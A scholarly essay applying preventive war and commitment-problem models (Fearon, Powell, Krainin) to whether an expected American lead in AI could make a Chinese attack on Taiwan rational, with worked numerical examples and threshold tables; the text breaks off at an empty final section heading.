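# Preventive war theory and Taiwan: could an expected US lead in AI make a Chinese attack rational?

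## Why an American lead in AI might matter to a decision about Taiwan

In international relations, preventive war theory explains why a state might start a war because it expects to be weaker later. In the last two years, several writers have applied the theory to artificial intelligence, and some of them to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory. They argue that if the Chinese government came to expect AI to give the United States large and lasting military and economic superiority, it would also expect any later settlement over Taiwan to be on American terms. Beijing might then prefer to fight over the island now, while its odds are tolerable, even if it would have chosen peace had it expected the balance of power to stay the same.

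Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that fear of an "insurmountable AI-enabled advantage" for the United States could lead China to speed up its efforts to control Taiwan and to cut off the flow of advanced chips to American companies. But they think politics will remain the main factor in China's decisions about Taiwan. They also say that China's weak economy and doubts about the readiness of its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), give its leader, Xi Jinping, reasons to wait, and they call it debatable whether Xi believes that very powerful AI is near. Their argument is therefore about what could happen if Chinese leaders changed their minds.

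### Taiwan's status and the American commitment

Taiwan has had a separate government since 1949, when the Communist Party took the mainland in the Chinese Civil War and the Nationalists retreated to the island. Chinese leaders have vowed ever since to take control of Taiwan by diplomacy or force, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). The first chapter of *The Boiling Moat*, a Hoover Institution book, says Xi has more than once described unification as a prerequisite for his broader aims for China.

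Beijing calls its policy "peaceful reunification", though it backs the policy with threats and regular military drills around the island. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick attribute the long peace partly to the chance that American forces would defend Taiwan, and partly to Beijing's hope that the Taiwanese public would eventually accept a political settlement. They think both supports have weakened. The Taiwanese public increasingly rejects unification, China's military has grown very fast, and Xi has ordered the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027. (An order to be ready is some way short of a decision to go.)

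The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires the United States to provide Taiwan with the means to defend itself, as DW notes, but does not commit it to fight. The United States follows a policy of "strategic ambiguity", which Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* defines as declining to state publicly whether it would intervene militarily if China attacked.

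The US commitment to Taiwan became less clear in 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) collects President Donald Trump's remarks from around the time of his May summit with Xi in Beijing. Asked whether the United States would defend Taiwan, Trump said "only one person" knew the answer, meaning himself. He complained about travelling 9,500 miles to fight a war and called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "good negotiating chip" with China. He also seemed to dismiss the Six Assurances, Reagan-era undertakings that include a statement that Washington has not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to Taiwan. His predecessor, Joe Biden, had pledged to defend the island.

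Other officials said that US policy had not changed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called coerced unification a "terrible mistake", and in June the US diplomat Michael DeSombre confirmed that the long-standing policy still stood (Sim, *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This was the existing US wording, although Xi had apparently hoped in May for the stronger word "oppose". The White House was still holding up the arms package.

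Doubt about American intervention makes an attack look less risky to Beijing. It also makes attacking soon somewhat less urgent, because a United States that is unwilling to fight for Taiwan today may also be unwilling to use any superiority it later gains from AI on Taiwan's behalf. The argument for attacking early is strongest if Beijing thinks that Washington is hesitant now but will be both stronger and firmer later, and present hesitation does not guarantee that later change.

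Templeman (2026), in *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*, describes the normal state of affairs as a long contest of coercive bargaining in which neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to go to war to change Taiwan's status. If that is right, for AI to lead to a Chinese attack, it would have to change Beijing's expectations enough to break a pattern that has held for decades.

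Taiwan's chip factories tie the island to AI. Companies need large amounts of compute (processing power) to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from advanced chips that American firms such as Nvidia design and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes, largely in Taiwan. People used to call this industry a "silicon shield" because China needed the chips too, so it would hesitate to endanger the factories. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls have been weakening the shield. The less China can buy from the factories, the less it would lose if they stopped production, while the United States would lose as much as before.

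### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, even though no attack on it is imminent. The oldest standard example is Sparta's war against Athens, which began in 431 BC. The Greek historian Thucydides thought the real cause was Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

A preemptive attack is one a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on June 5, 1967, which destroyed much of the Egyptian air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai. Israel's leaders said they faced an imminent threat, and historians still argue about how imminent it was.

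People often use "preemptive" and "preventive" interchangeably, but the reasoning behind the two kinds of war is different. A state that preempts thinks war is coming anyway and wants the advantage of striking first. A state that starts a preventive war gives up what could have been years of peace because of three predictions, each of which can be wrong: that the other side will grow stronger, that it will then use its strength, and that fighting now will turn out better than living with the result.

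A Chinese attack on Taiwan out of fear of American AI would be preventive in this sense, since the scenario does not require anyone to be about to attack China. The line between prevention and preemption can be blurry, however. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes that a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. An attack to stop the rival from acquiring that ability would still be preventive, although it resembles preemption, because a rival that is about to acquire the ability to strike has not necessarily decided to do so.

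The Taiwan case is also unusual because Beijing fears the growth of the United States but would attack Taiwan. Sparta, by contrast, fought Athens, the rival whose growth it feared. China would invade or blockade an island of about 23 million people to affect its position against the United States, and whether the United States joined the war would be partly up to Washington.

### AGI and decisive strategic advantage

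The forecasts in this debate mostly concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning here AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed definition. Contributors to the RAND collection chose their own, and its editors found that most had in mind a system that can do valuable tasks at or beyond human level, across a general range of work and with some autonomy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to match the most competent humans, and reserve the word superintelligence for far more capable systems. They note that a few writers maintain AGI has already arrived. Whether a system counts as AGI hardly matters for a decision about Taiwan, because Beijing would care about the system's effect on the balance of power.

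The main reason to think AI would shift that balance further than other new technologies have is that AI can help to build better AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems assist with research and engineering, which yields more capable systems that speed up the next round. If the loop runs fast enough (an "intelligence explosion"), a country that starts a few months ahead could finish with a very large lead. They think the early stages may already be visible in the role that AI coding agents now play in AI engineering.

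The most extreme possibility is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one state to secure its preferred outcomes over all rivals and to keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The military fear is that a state could use AI to find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to run a missile defence that lets nothing through, so that the rival's nuclear weapons no longer deter anyone. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that countermeasures would defeat such schemes.

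Beijing's beliefs could matter even if Fearon is right about the technology. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do, so fear of a disarming strike could motivate preventive action even if such a strike were not feasible. Katzke and Futerman (2025) use a similar idea to argue against racing. Americans who want to race for superintelligence typically assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, China has strong reason to fear losing the race, and the race itself makes great power war more likely. Someone who thinks AI will bring only moderate military gains can reject both the case for racing and the prediction of war.

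The claim about Taiwan also doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage over all US rivals. To shut China out of Taiwan, the United States would only have to become able to defeat an invasion reliably enough that Beijing gave up on the option, and a much smaller gain from AI might be enough for that.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that any of this would lead to war. Policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to picture a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they do not rule war out. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think states might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly pulling far ahead of all others. They expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war, even if the crisis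 began for other reasons.

### China as the declining state

Most writing about power shifts in Asia describes China as the rising state and the United States as the established power with a position to lose. Xi did the same in May, when he cautioned Trump about the "Thucydides trap", the supposed tendency of a rising power and an established one to end up at war. On this view, the danger is that the United States would start a preventive war to stop China before it grew too strong.

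The claim about AI reverses the roles, making the United States the rising state and China the declining one. Decline here is relative, so China would still be the declining state if its economy grew and its navy added ships every year but American power grew faster.

Chinese opinion therefore matters, and the public signs of it do not fit the claim very well. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes an increasingly prevalent narrative in China that the country is rising while the United States declines, and Xi repeated this view at the summit, by Trump's account. A leader who believes that time is on his side has good reason to wait. The institute worries instead that an overconfident Beijing will read American and Taiwanese ambiguity as weakness and push too hard. That could also lead to war, but for nearly the opposite reason to the one in preventive war theory. Xinhua's account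 of the Shenzhen meeting treats Taiwan and AI as separate subjects, and has Xi calling for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks. This separation is weak evidence against the claim, since no government would announce a fear of falling behind in a summit readout.

Some writers thought China's window to act was closing even before AI became part of the debate. In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion (Pt. II)*, an interviewer summarizes Hal Brands and Michael Beckley's book *Danger Zone* as arguing that China's economic prospects are poor enough to make an invasion a matter of now or never. Their argument rests on China's own slowdown, so it could hold without an American breakthrough in AI.

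A war could also come too early for AI to be the cause. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a decent chance of a conflict before either the US or Chinese government takes AGI very seriously. It cites the special invasion barges China is building and its landing exercises with civilian ferries. A Chinese attack alone would not show that fear of AI was the motive.

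### Two motives for an attack

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggest that Beijing could see an offensive as a way to achieve "reunification" and remove its disadvantage in AI at the same time. These two motives are better considered separately because they depend on different assumptions.

The denial motive for attacking Taiwan is to slow or stop the American gain from AI. It makes sense only if the attack cuts the supply of chips, the loss of chips slows American AI, and the delay is long enough to change which country ends up stronger. China would not need to govern Taiwan, since a blockade or the destruction of a few factories might be enough. The motive is also temporary, because TSMC is building plants in Arizona, and an attack would deny the United States less as more of the work moves there. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it unlikely that the United States would be meaningfully independent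 of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask the broader question of whether states could be tempted into war over AGI, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals.

Under the seizure motive, China attacks to take Taiwan before American power makes that impossible. The chip factories could be irrelevant, and the motive would remain even if TSMC moved all of them to Arizona. For the attack to achieve its aim, China would have to conquer the island, and a stronger United States would have to be unable to reverse the conquest later.

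That last condition becomes harder to meet as the expected US lead grows. A larger lead gives Beijing more reason to hurry, but less reason to think it could keep Taiwan. A United States with a decisive strategic advantage could, by definition, get its way over Taiwan, including by forcing China to leave. So the seizure motive seems most plausible if Beijing expects a moderate shift, after which the United States could stop an invasion at sea but would lose too much, or risk too much, by expelling an army already on the island. A very large expected shift is less of a problem for the denial motive, provided the attack would prevent that shift.

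An attack might also achieve only one of the two aims. China might take Taiwan while American AI development continued on existing chips and data centres, leaving Beijing to hold the island against a hostile and much stronger United States. Or it might shut down the chip factories but fail to land, which would gain it some time in AI but probably end any prospect of a peaceful settlement with the Taiwanese.

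## How a coming loss of power can make war rational

War destroys things that both sides value, so whatever terms a war ends on, both states would have done better to agree to those terms beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) offers a theory of why rational governments sometimes go to war anyway.

An expected loss of power does not by itself explain a preventive war. The rising state wants to avoid war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer the declining state enough to keep the peace, both now and in later years. An explanation also has to show why no such offer would work.

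### The bargaining range

Fearon's example is two people who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

Suppose everything in dispute between the United States and China is worth 1 in total. Let p be the chance that the United States would win a war, and d the share of the total that the war would destroy. A war is then worth p(1−d) to the United States and (1−p)(1−d) to China. These add up to 1−d, so a peaceful settlement leaves an extra d to share. If the odds are even and a war would destroy a fifth of the total, fighting is worth 0.4 to each side, and both prefer any settlement that gives the United States between 0.4 and 0.6.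 A more destructive war widens this range.

Fearon assumes that there is a true probability of victory (even if the two governments disagree about it), that leaders dislike all-or-nothing gambles, and that they can divide the stake finely enough to choose a split inside the range. Under these assumptions a settlement always exists, and he finds two convincing reasons why states might still fail to reach it. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that they have an interest in hiding or exaggerating. They may also face a commitment problem, meaning that a state cannot bind itself to terms it will have reason to break once it is stronger. Preventive war comes from the commitment problem, so it can happen even when both governments agree about who is stronger, who is growing and what the other wants.

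### Why the rising state's promise is not credible

Suppose Beijing and Washington both expect AI to make the United States much stronger within a few years. Washington could offer Beijing generous terms over Taiwan and promise to keep to them. But once the United States was stronger, it could demand better terms for itself, and Beijing would give in because fighting would then be the worse choice. No court or police force could make Washington keep the old agreement. Beijing can foresee this, so it has little reason to rely on the promise.

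This distrust need not come from doubts about the rival's character. In Fearon's model each side understands the other's motives perfectly, and the promise fails anyway because the rising state will have both the means and a reason to ask for more. A sincere American president would be only a little help to Beijing, since that president's successors could still use the new power. (Treaties or limits on the power itself might do better.)

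Fearon points out that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If Beijing could commit to fighting later, at bad odds, rather than accept larger American demands, its bargaining position would not worsen and it would have no need to fight now. But carrying out that threat later would hurt Beijing more than giving in, and Washington would know it.

The argument works the same way whichever country is rising. Kocher used it in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* to warn of war between the United States and China as the Chinese economy overtook the American one. Delaney applies it in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* to a state close to building superintelligence. He thinks commitment problems add more to the risk of war than hidden information does. Delaney calls such a war "pre-emptive", though in the terms used here it would be preventive.

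### Powell's condition for war

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a condition for how large a shift in power has to be to make war rational. The condition compares what the declining state gets by fighting now with the most it could get by staying at peace.

Suppose the thing in dispute yields a benefit of 1 every year, forever. States care less about next year than about this one, so next year's benefit counts for δ, a number between 0 and 1, the following year's for δ², and so on. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1−δ). The rising state would win a war this year with probability p, and a war in any later year with probability p+Δ. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole stream permanently, minus the share d that the fighting destroys.

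If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 1−p, and its expected payoff is

(1−p)(1−d)/(1−δ).

If it stays at peace, the most it can receive this year is everything, which is 1. From next year on, the rising state could get (p+Δ)(1−d) a year by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the declining state at most 1−(p+Δ)(1−d) a year, starting next year. The declining state therefore prefers to fight if

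(1−p)(1−d)/(1−δ) > 1 + δ[1−(p+Δ)(1−d)]/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and rearranging gives

(1−d)[δ(p+Δ)−p] > d.

For a patient state, which cares about next year almost as much as this one, δ is close to 1. The two p's then cancel, which leaves

Δ(1−d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting at today's odds instead of next year's, and the right side is what the war destroys. When the inequality holds, the rising state could give the declining state everything that peace saves and still not make up for the declining state's coming loss of power.

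Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, so fighting now is worth 0.4 a year to China. If the American chance of victory is going to rise to 0.7, the United States could later get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by fighting. That leaves up to 0.44 for China, so peace is better for it. If the American chance is going to rise to 0.8, the United States could get 0.64, leaving China at most 0.36, and China does better to fight now. The break-even point is a rise to 0.75, a shift of 0.25.

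The table gives the threshold for a patient state at different costs of war. Because no probability can exceed 1, a shift of a given size is possible only if the United States starts out weak enough, and the last column shows how weak. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Share destroyed by war (d) | Shift needed (Δ must exceed) | Possible only if p today is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
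| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 or more | no shift is enough | never |

If the state has an even chance of winning today, the condition cannot hold for a war that would destroy a third or more of the stake. Impatience raises the threshold because an impatient state puts more weight on the good terms it could get this year. With p = 0.5, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the shift has to exceed 0.33, compared with 0.25 for a state that does not discount the future.

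However, these thresholds rest on an assumption favorable to peace, that the declining state gets everything saved by avoiding war after the shift. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands and keeps those savings, so the declining state gets only what it could expect from fighting at the new, worse odds. If I use Fearon's assumption in Powell's model, with δ = 0.9 and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold drops from 0.33 to about 0.08.

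A very patient state would fight over almost any lasting shift. Powell therefore describes his condition as sufficient for war, and explains that a state with more bargaining power is better protected against decline. So Beijing's decision would depend on its guesses about both how strong the United States would be and how hard it would then bargain.

It also matters that the two models treat the cost of war differently. In Powell's model, war permanently destroys a share of the benefits, while in Fearon's it imposes a one-off cost, which is small to a patient state compared with an endless stream of benefits. A war over Taiwan would have both kinds of cost. Trade might recover in a few years, but a lasting break with China's main customers would be closer to Powell's model.

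### Fear of the later peace

Even if the United States would never attack China, as some people object, China could still have something to prevent. Fearon stresses that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it fears an attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. An Iraq that held both Kuwait and Saudi Arabia would not have gone on to invade the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over the price of oil.

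A better objection is that the later peace might not be much worse for Beijing than the present one. Beijing does not govern Taiwan now. If a much stronger United States left the island's status alone, Beijing would have roughly what it has today, which it has preferred to war for decades. But it would lose the prospect of getting Taiwan later, by pressure or by force. I think the case for a preventive attack depends heavily on how much Beijing's patience rests on that prospect.

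 The later peace would be worse still if Washington used its new strength to support formal independence or to station forces on the island.

Chinese leaders might also fear for their own rule. Fearon (2026), in *What explains increasing risk of military conflict*, argues that autocrats have good reason to believe the United States would be happy to see them overthrown, and that it cannot credibly promise to stay out of a domestic uprising. He cites Libya, where Western forces intervened in 2011 and Muammar Gaddafi fell. Taking Taiwan would not remove this fear, but Fearon thinks democratic states would then find it harder to threaten China's trade and access to the sea during a Chinese domestic crisis.

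The value of d also depends on what the leaders believe is at stake, because d measures the damage relative to the stake. If only Taiwan is at stake, the damage to China from a war with the United States could easily exceed half of what the island is worth to it, and then no shift in power would satisfy Powell's condition. If the leaders believe that the survival of their regime is at stake, the same damage is a smaller share of the stake. Fear of American AI could therefore make war more attractive in two ways, by raising the expected shift in power and by making the damage look smaller relative to the stake.

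Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, so a state may prefer fighting one war to paying indefinitely. President Dwight Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war". In Powell's model, at least one side prefers to fight if war would destroy a smaller share of the total than the two sides together spend on deterring each other. The United States and China spend only a small part of their national output on their armed forces, so this motive looks weak unless an arms race became far more expensive or leaders expected a war to do very little damage.

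### How well the model fits Taiwan

Powell's basic model treats each state as a single decision-maker. In an extension, he divides one state into a faction in power and a faction out of power. The faction in power may choose war if victory would help it stay there, even though the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. The temptation grows if victory is likely, the war would do little damage and losing office would hurt the faction badly. In his slides, Fearon describes unification as an achievement Xi would like credit for and as important to the Communist Party's legitimacy, so a quick victory could strengthen Xi at home. A defeat could weaken him, which gives him a reason for caution when the outcome is uncertain.

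Taiwan's own government and voters are missing from the two-player model. The rising state in Powell's model can hand over everything in the first year to gain time. Washington could not hand over Taiwan, because a large and durable majority of Taiwanese oppose joining the People's Republic. Washington could withdraw its support, but Beijing would still face their opposition.

The assumption that war settles the matter for good fits even less well, because the United States would survive a war over Taiwan and might later reverse the result. Suppose China expected to keep only a share k of what it won. With p = 0.5, d = 0.2 and a patient China, the shift would then have to exceed 0.75 − 0.5k, which is 0.25 if China expects to keep everything and about 0.38 if it expects to keep three-quarters. If it expects to keep half or less, no shift is enough, because the American chance of victory would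 have to rise above 1. The possibility of reversal mainly weakens the seizure motive.

In the basic model, power shifts for reasons outside the bargaining, such as faster economic growth. Bargaining over Taiwan could itself change the balance of power, because the island makes advanced chips and lies in a strategic position. The Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, are a standard example of territory that gives its holder a military advantage. Powell reports Fearon's finding that if small concessions cause only small changes in power, the two sides can adjust step by step without fighting, even though each concession makes the rival stronger and able to ask for more. War requires a sudden jump in power. If the state making the concessions has the bargaining power, the jump has to exceed d/(1−d), the same threshold as before.

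Control of Taiwan would be hard to transfer in small steps. Fearon notes that Chinese control would make it easier to pressure American allies, especially Japan, whose Ryukyu Islands are highly vulnerable. The United States and Japan therefore have strategic reasons to refuse the concession that would most satisfy Beijing. The basic model leaves out that the growth of American AI is partly a choice, and that Washington could conceal some of it from Beijing.

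### Whether Taiwan is indivisible

The two sides seem unable to share sovereignty over Taiwan. In 1995 Fearon accepted that an indivisible stake could in principle cause a war, but he doubted that many stakes are indivisible. States can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President William McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. When such deals are impossible, Fearon thinks the cause is usually domestic politics or a similar obstacle, and seldom the nature of the stake.

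Powell argues that indivisibility is itself a commitment problem. If a territory can't be divided, war is like a lottery in which one side gets the territory with probability p, the other gets it with probability 1−p, and the fighting destroys a share d of its value. The two sides could instead hold a real lottery with the same odds and destroy nothing. If the territory is worth 1 and the odds are even, the lottery is worth 0.5 to each side, while a war that destroys a fifth of the value is worth 0.4. Both sides prefer the lottery before the draw, but afterwards the loser has nothing and could still expect 0.4 from fighting, so it has an incentive to break the agreement. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of going to court but only works if it is binding.

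One possible compromise would give Beijing formal sovereignty and let Taiwan keep its political and economic autonomy. Beijing promises something like this under its "one country, two systems" formula. In his 2026 slides, Fearon argues that Beijing cannot credibly commit to respecting such a deal, citing Hong Kong. Beijing promised the territory considerable autonomy when Britain handed it over in 1997, but imposed a national security law to suppress dissent after the 2019 protests. Fearon concludes that without a credible promise of autonomy, the dispute is effectively all-or-nothing.

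Lin (2022), in *"One China" and the Cross-Taiwan Strait Commitment Problem*, reaches a similar view from the history of the dispute. The dispute began as a contest over indivisible sovereignty, with each government claiming to represent the whole of China. Taipei stopped competing for that role in 1991, yet the dispute continued because each side fears what the other would do with a concession. Beijing worries that any compromise on its "one-China principle" would strengthen Taiwan's claim to be a separate state and help it towards formal independence. Taipei worries that accepting "one China", even in words, would strengthen Beijing's claim and make coercion easier.

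There are two commitment problems. China cannot convincingly promise Taipei that it would respect Taiwan's autonomy after unification, and the United States cannot convincingly promise Beijing that it would not exploit a lead in AI. The present arrangement avoids the first problem because neither Taipei nor Beijing has to give up its main protection. Taiwan governs itself and keeps its own forces, while Beijing keeps its claim and its ability to attack if Taiwan declares independence. A large enough American lead would weaken Beijing's ability to attack, leaving it less able to hold Taipei and Washington to the arrangement.

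## How large, fast and lasting the shift would have to be

In the example used so far, a patient China fights if it expects the American chance of victory to rise by more than 0.25 within a year. Armed forces rarely absorb a new technology that quickly. If AI changes the odds in a war over Taiwan, the change may well take several years, and the two governments could try to adjust along the way.

### Adjusting terms as power shifts

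In the more general form of Powell's (2006) condition, bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, the share d that the two sides save by not fighting.

Suppose war would again destroy a fifth of the stake, but the American chance of victory starts at 0.5 and rises by only 0.05 a year. Fighting is worth 0.40 a year to the United States now, 0.44 next year and 0.48 the year after. China can keep the peace by letting the American share grow by 0.04 each year, perhaps by tolerating larger arms sales to Taiwan or more official contact between Washington and Taipei. Each concession is much smaller than the 0.2 that a war would destroy, so it is not worth China fighting in any single year to avoid the next one.

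This result does not depend on the number of steps. Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) restates a model in which the rising state gains Δ in each of T periods and then stops. His condition for war compares the gain in one period with the cost of fighting and does not include T.

This is a problem because the modeler chooses how long a period is. A rise of 0.3 over a year is one large step if the two governments can revise their terms once a year, but twelve steps of 0.025 if they can revise them every month. With short enough periods, any smooth shift looks harmless, even though many small concessions could leave China with far less than it would have won by fighting at the start.

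### Krainin's condition for a long shift

Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) shows that a slow but persistent shift in power can also cause war, because the calculation is based on the total shift.

Scale the entire stream of benefits, from now on, to 1. If China fights now, it can expect (1−p)(1−d). If it stays at peace, the shift finishes after T years, when the American chance of victory has reached p_T. From then on the United States will not settle for less than p_T(1−d). Benefits that start in T years count for δ^T today, so this American claim is worth δ^T·p_T·(1−d), and China can get at most what remains. China therefore prefers war if

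(1−p)(1−d) > 1 − δ^T·p_T·(1−d).

When T is 1, this is the same as Powell's condition.

Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95 a year. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to China. If the shift takes three years, the American claim is worth 0.857 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.617. That leaves China at most 0.383, so it does better to fight. If the shift takes four years, the American claim is worth 0.586. That leaves China up to 0.414, so a peaceful settlement can be better for it than war.

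Powell's one-step condition fails at every step of the three-year case. The American chance rises by about 0.133 a year, and the left side of his condition, (1−d)[δ(p+Δ)−p], is 0.08 in each of the first two years and 0.07 in the third, when it would have to exceed 0.2. The two results differ because the one-step calculation assumes that, from next year onwards, China keeps everything except what the United States could win at next year's odds. But the United States will be stronger again the year after that, and will then demand more.

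An attack that made sense at the start can also stop making sense within a year, even though two-thirds of the shift China feared is still to come. If China waits out the first year, the American chance of winning is 0.63 and fighting is worth only 0.29 to China, while peace could still give it up to 0.35.

The table gives the longest shift, in whole years, for which Krainin's condition holds when the odds start even and δ is 0.95.

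| American chance after the shift | War destroys 0.1 | War destroys 0.2 | War destroys 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2 years | never | never |
| 0.8 | 5 years | 1 year | never |
| 0.9 | 7 years | 3 years | never |
| 1.0 | 9 years | 5 years | 1 year |

The most important factor is how much of the stake war would destroy. If war would destroy 30 percent, even a shift that made American victory certain would have to be complete within a year to make a Chinese attack rational.

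The results also depend heavily on patience. In the case worked above, the longest shift that still leads to war is one year if δ is 0.9, nine years if it is 0.98 and 18 years if it is 0.99. For a state that does not discount the future at all, the speed of the shift does not matter and the condition becomes (p_T−p)(1−d) > d, which is Powell's threshold applied to the total shift. Patience therefore makes a slow decline more dangerous in this model, although people usually think of it as a reason for Beijing to wait. The Communist Party has waited for Taiwan since 1949, which suggests a high δ. An ageing leader who wants unification in his lifetime would have a lower δ, and would care less about a shift that finished after he had gone.

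These time limits are short partly because the calculation, like Powell's, assumes that China gets everything in dispute until the shift is complete, and Washington could not deliver that. Suppose instead that China gets an even share, 0.5 a year, until the shift is complete, and then 0.28 a year, the most it could hold by that point. With the other numbers unchanged, China does better to fight even if the shift takes 15 years. This compares war with only one possible settlement, and Washington could improve the offer with concessions on trade or on its forces in the region. But much of the difference between three years and 15 depends on how much the United States could actually give.

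### How often power has shifted that fast

The largest one-year shift that Powell found between great powers was 6.8 percent. If we loosely treat this as a rise of 0.068 in the chance of victory, it meets his one-step condition only if war would destroy less than about 6 percent of the stake. Six consecutive years of such shifts would raise the American chance of victory from 0.5 to about 0.9. Under Krainin's condition with d = 0.2, this would be too slow to guarantee war if δ is 0.95, but fast enough if δ is 0.98.

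Powell thought the shifts caused by differences in economic growth were probably too small to explain wars through this mechanism. He added that it is extremely hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model. He found rapid shifts easier to explain in legislatures, where one election can give a weak party the powers of a majority, which it will probably soon lose.

In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) also call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Military strength can change faster than population or industry, because a government can double its military budget or demobilize an army within a year or two. This suggests that a fast shift from AI would have to come from making armed forces much more effective, since national output would take longer to respond. The historical record is therefore good evidence that ordinary growth rarely produces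 the required shift, but much weaker evidence about what a new military technology could do.

Researchers have also tested whether expected shifts lead to war. Ordinary measures of power show only what has already happened, so *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each state in a pair is to win a future war between them. When one state's expected chance of winning goes up, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory, but Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, estimate that the effect accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in conflict in the data.

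Frendem and colleagues think one reason is that in Powell's model the shift happens whatever the two states do. In their version, the rising state has to pay to arm at each step, and it could spend the money on something else. Slow shifts can then cause war in another way, because the declining state may prefer one war to many years of concessions that also have to cover the rising state's spending on arms. But the rising state can also agree to stop arming in return for better terms, and in their model such a bargain can hold under the conditions in which earlier models predict only war. A shift that meets Powell's or Krainin's condition therefore makes war certain only if no agreement between the two governments could stop it.

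### How long the lead would have to last

So far we have assumed that the rising state keeps its new strength forever. A US lead in AI might be temporary, since China could catch up.

Powell reviews several models in which strength is temporary. One is Fearon's account of secessionist civil wars, in which a government is briefly weak and would like to avoid war by offering a rebel group regional autonomy. The rebels would accept autonomy only if they expected it to last for years, but the government will probably recover soon and then take it back. So the rebels fight during their brief advantage, because winning could give them permanent independence.

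In these models, a temporary lead counts as permanent if the leader can use it to impose a lasting settlement. A two-year American lead could then frighten Beijing as much as a fifty-year one. The shorter lead might even be more dangerous in one respect, because if Washington expected China to catch up, it would have its own reason to use its advantage before it disappeared.

But a lasting settlement over Taiwan would be hard to impose. The United States might use two years of superiority to recognize Taiwan as an independent state and station troops there. Once China had caught up, it could threaten war again with roughly the same chance of winning as before, and nobody could hold it to promises it had made under pressure. The garrison would make an invasion harder, so part of the gain might survive. To make the whole gain last, the United States would have to do something China could not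 undo after catching up, such as destroying China's nuclear forces, bringing down its government or permanently blocking its development of AI.

If the United States can't do anything of this kind, a short lead costs China much less. The first L years of the stream make up a share 1−δ^L of its total value. Losing Δ in each of those years therefore costs

Δ(1−δ^L)

of the total. For a loss of 0.4 a year over two years, with δ = 0.95, this is 0.4 × 0.0975, or about 0.04. A permanent loss of the same annual size would cost 0.4, ten times as much.

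Suppose China now receives an even share, worth 0.5, and a war would be worth 0.4 to it. China would lose 0.1 by fighting and 0.04 by putting up with a two-year US lead, so it should wait. With these numbers, attacking is the better choice only if China expects the lead to last about six years or more. This assumes that war would spare China the whole loss from the lead. If China expected to win Taiwan and then lose it again, or to fall behind in AI anyway, the lead would have to last even longer.

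### What these conditions mean for AI

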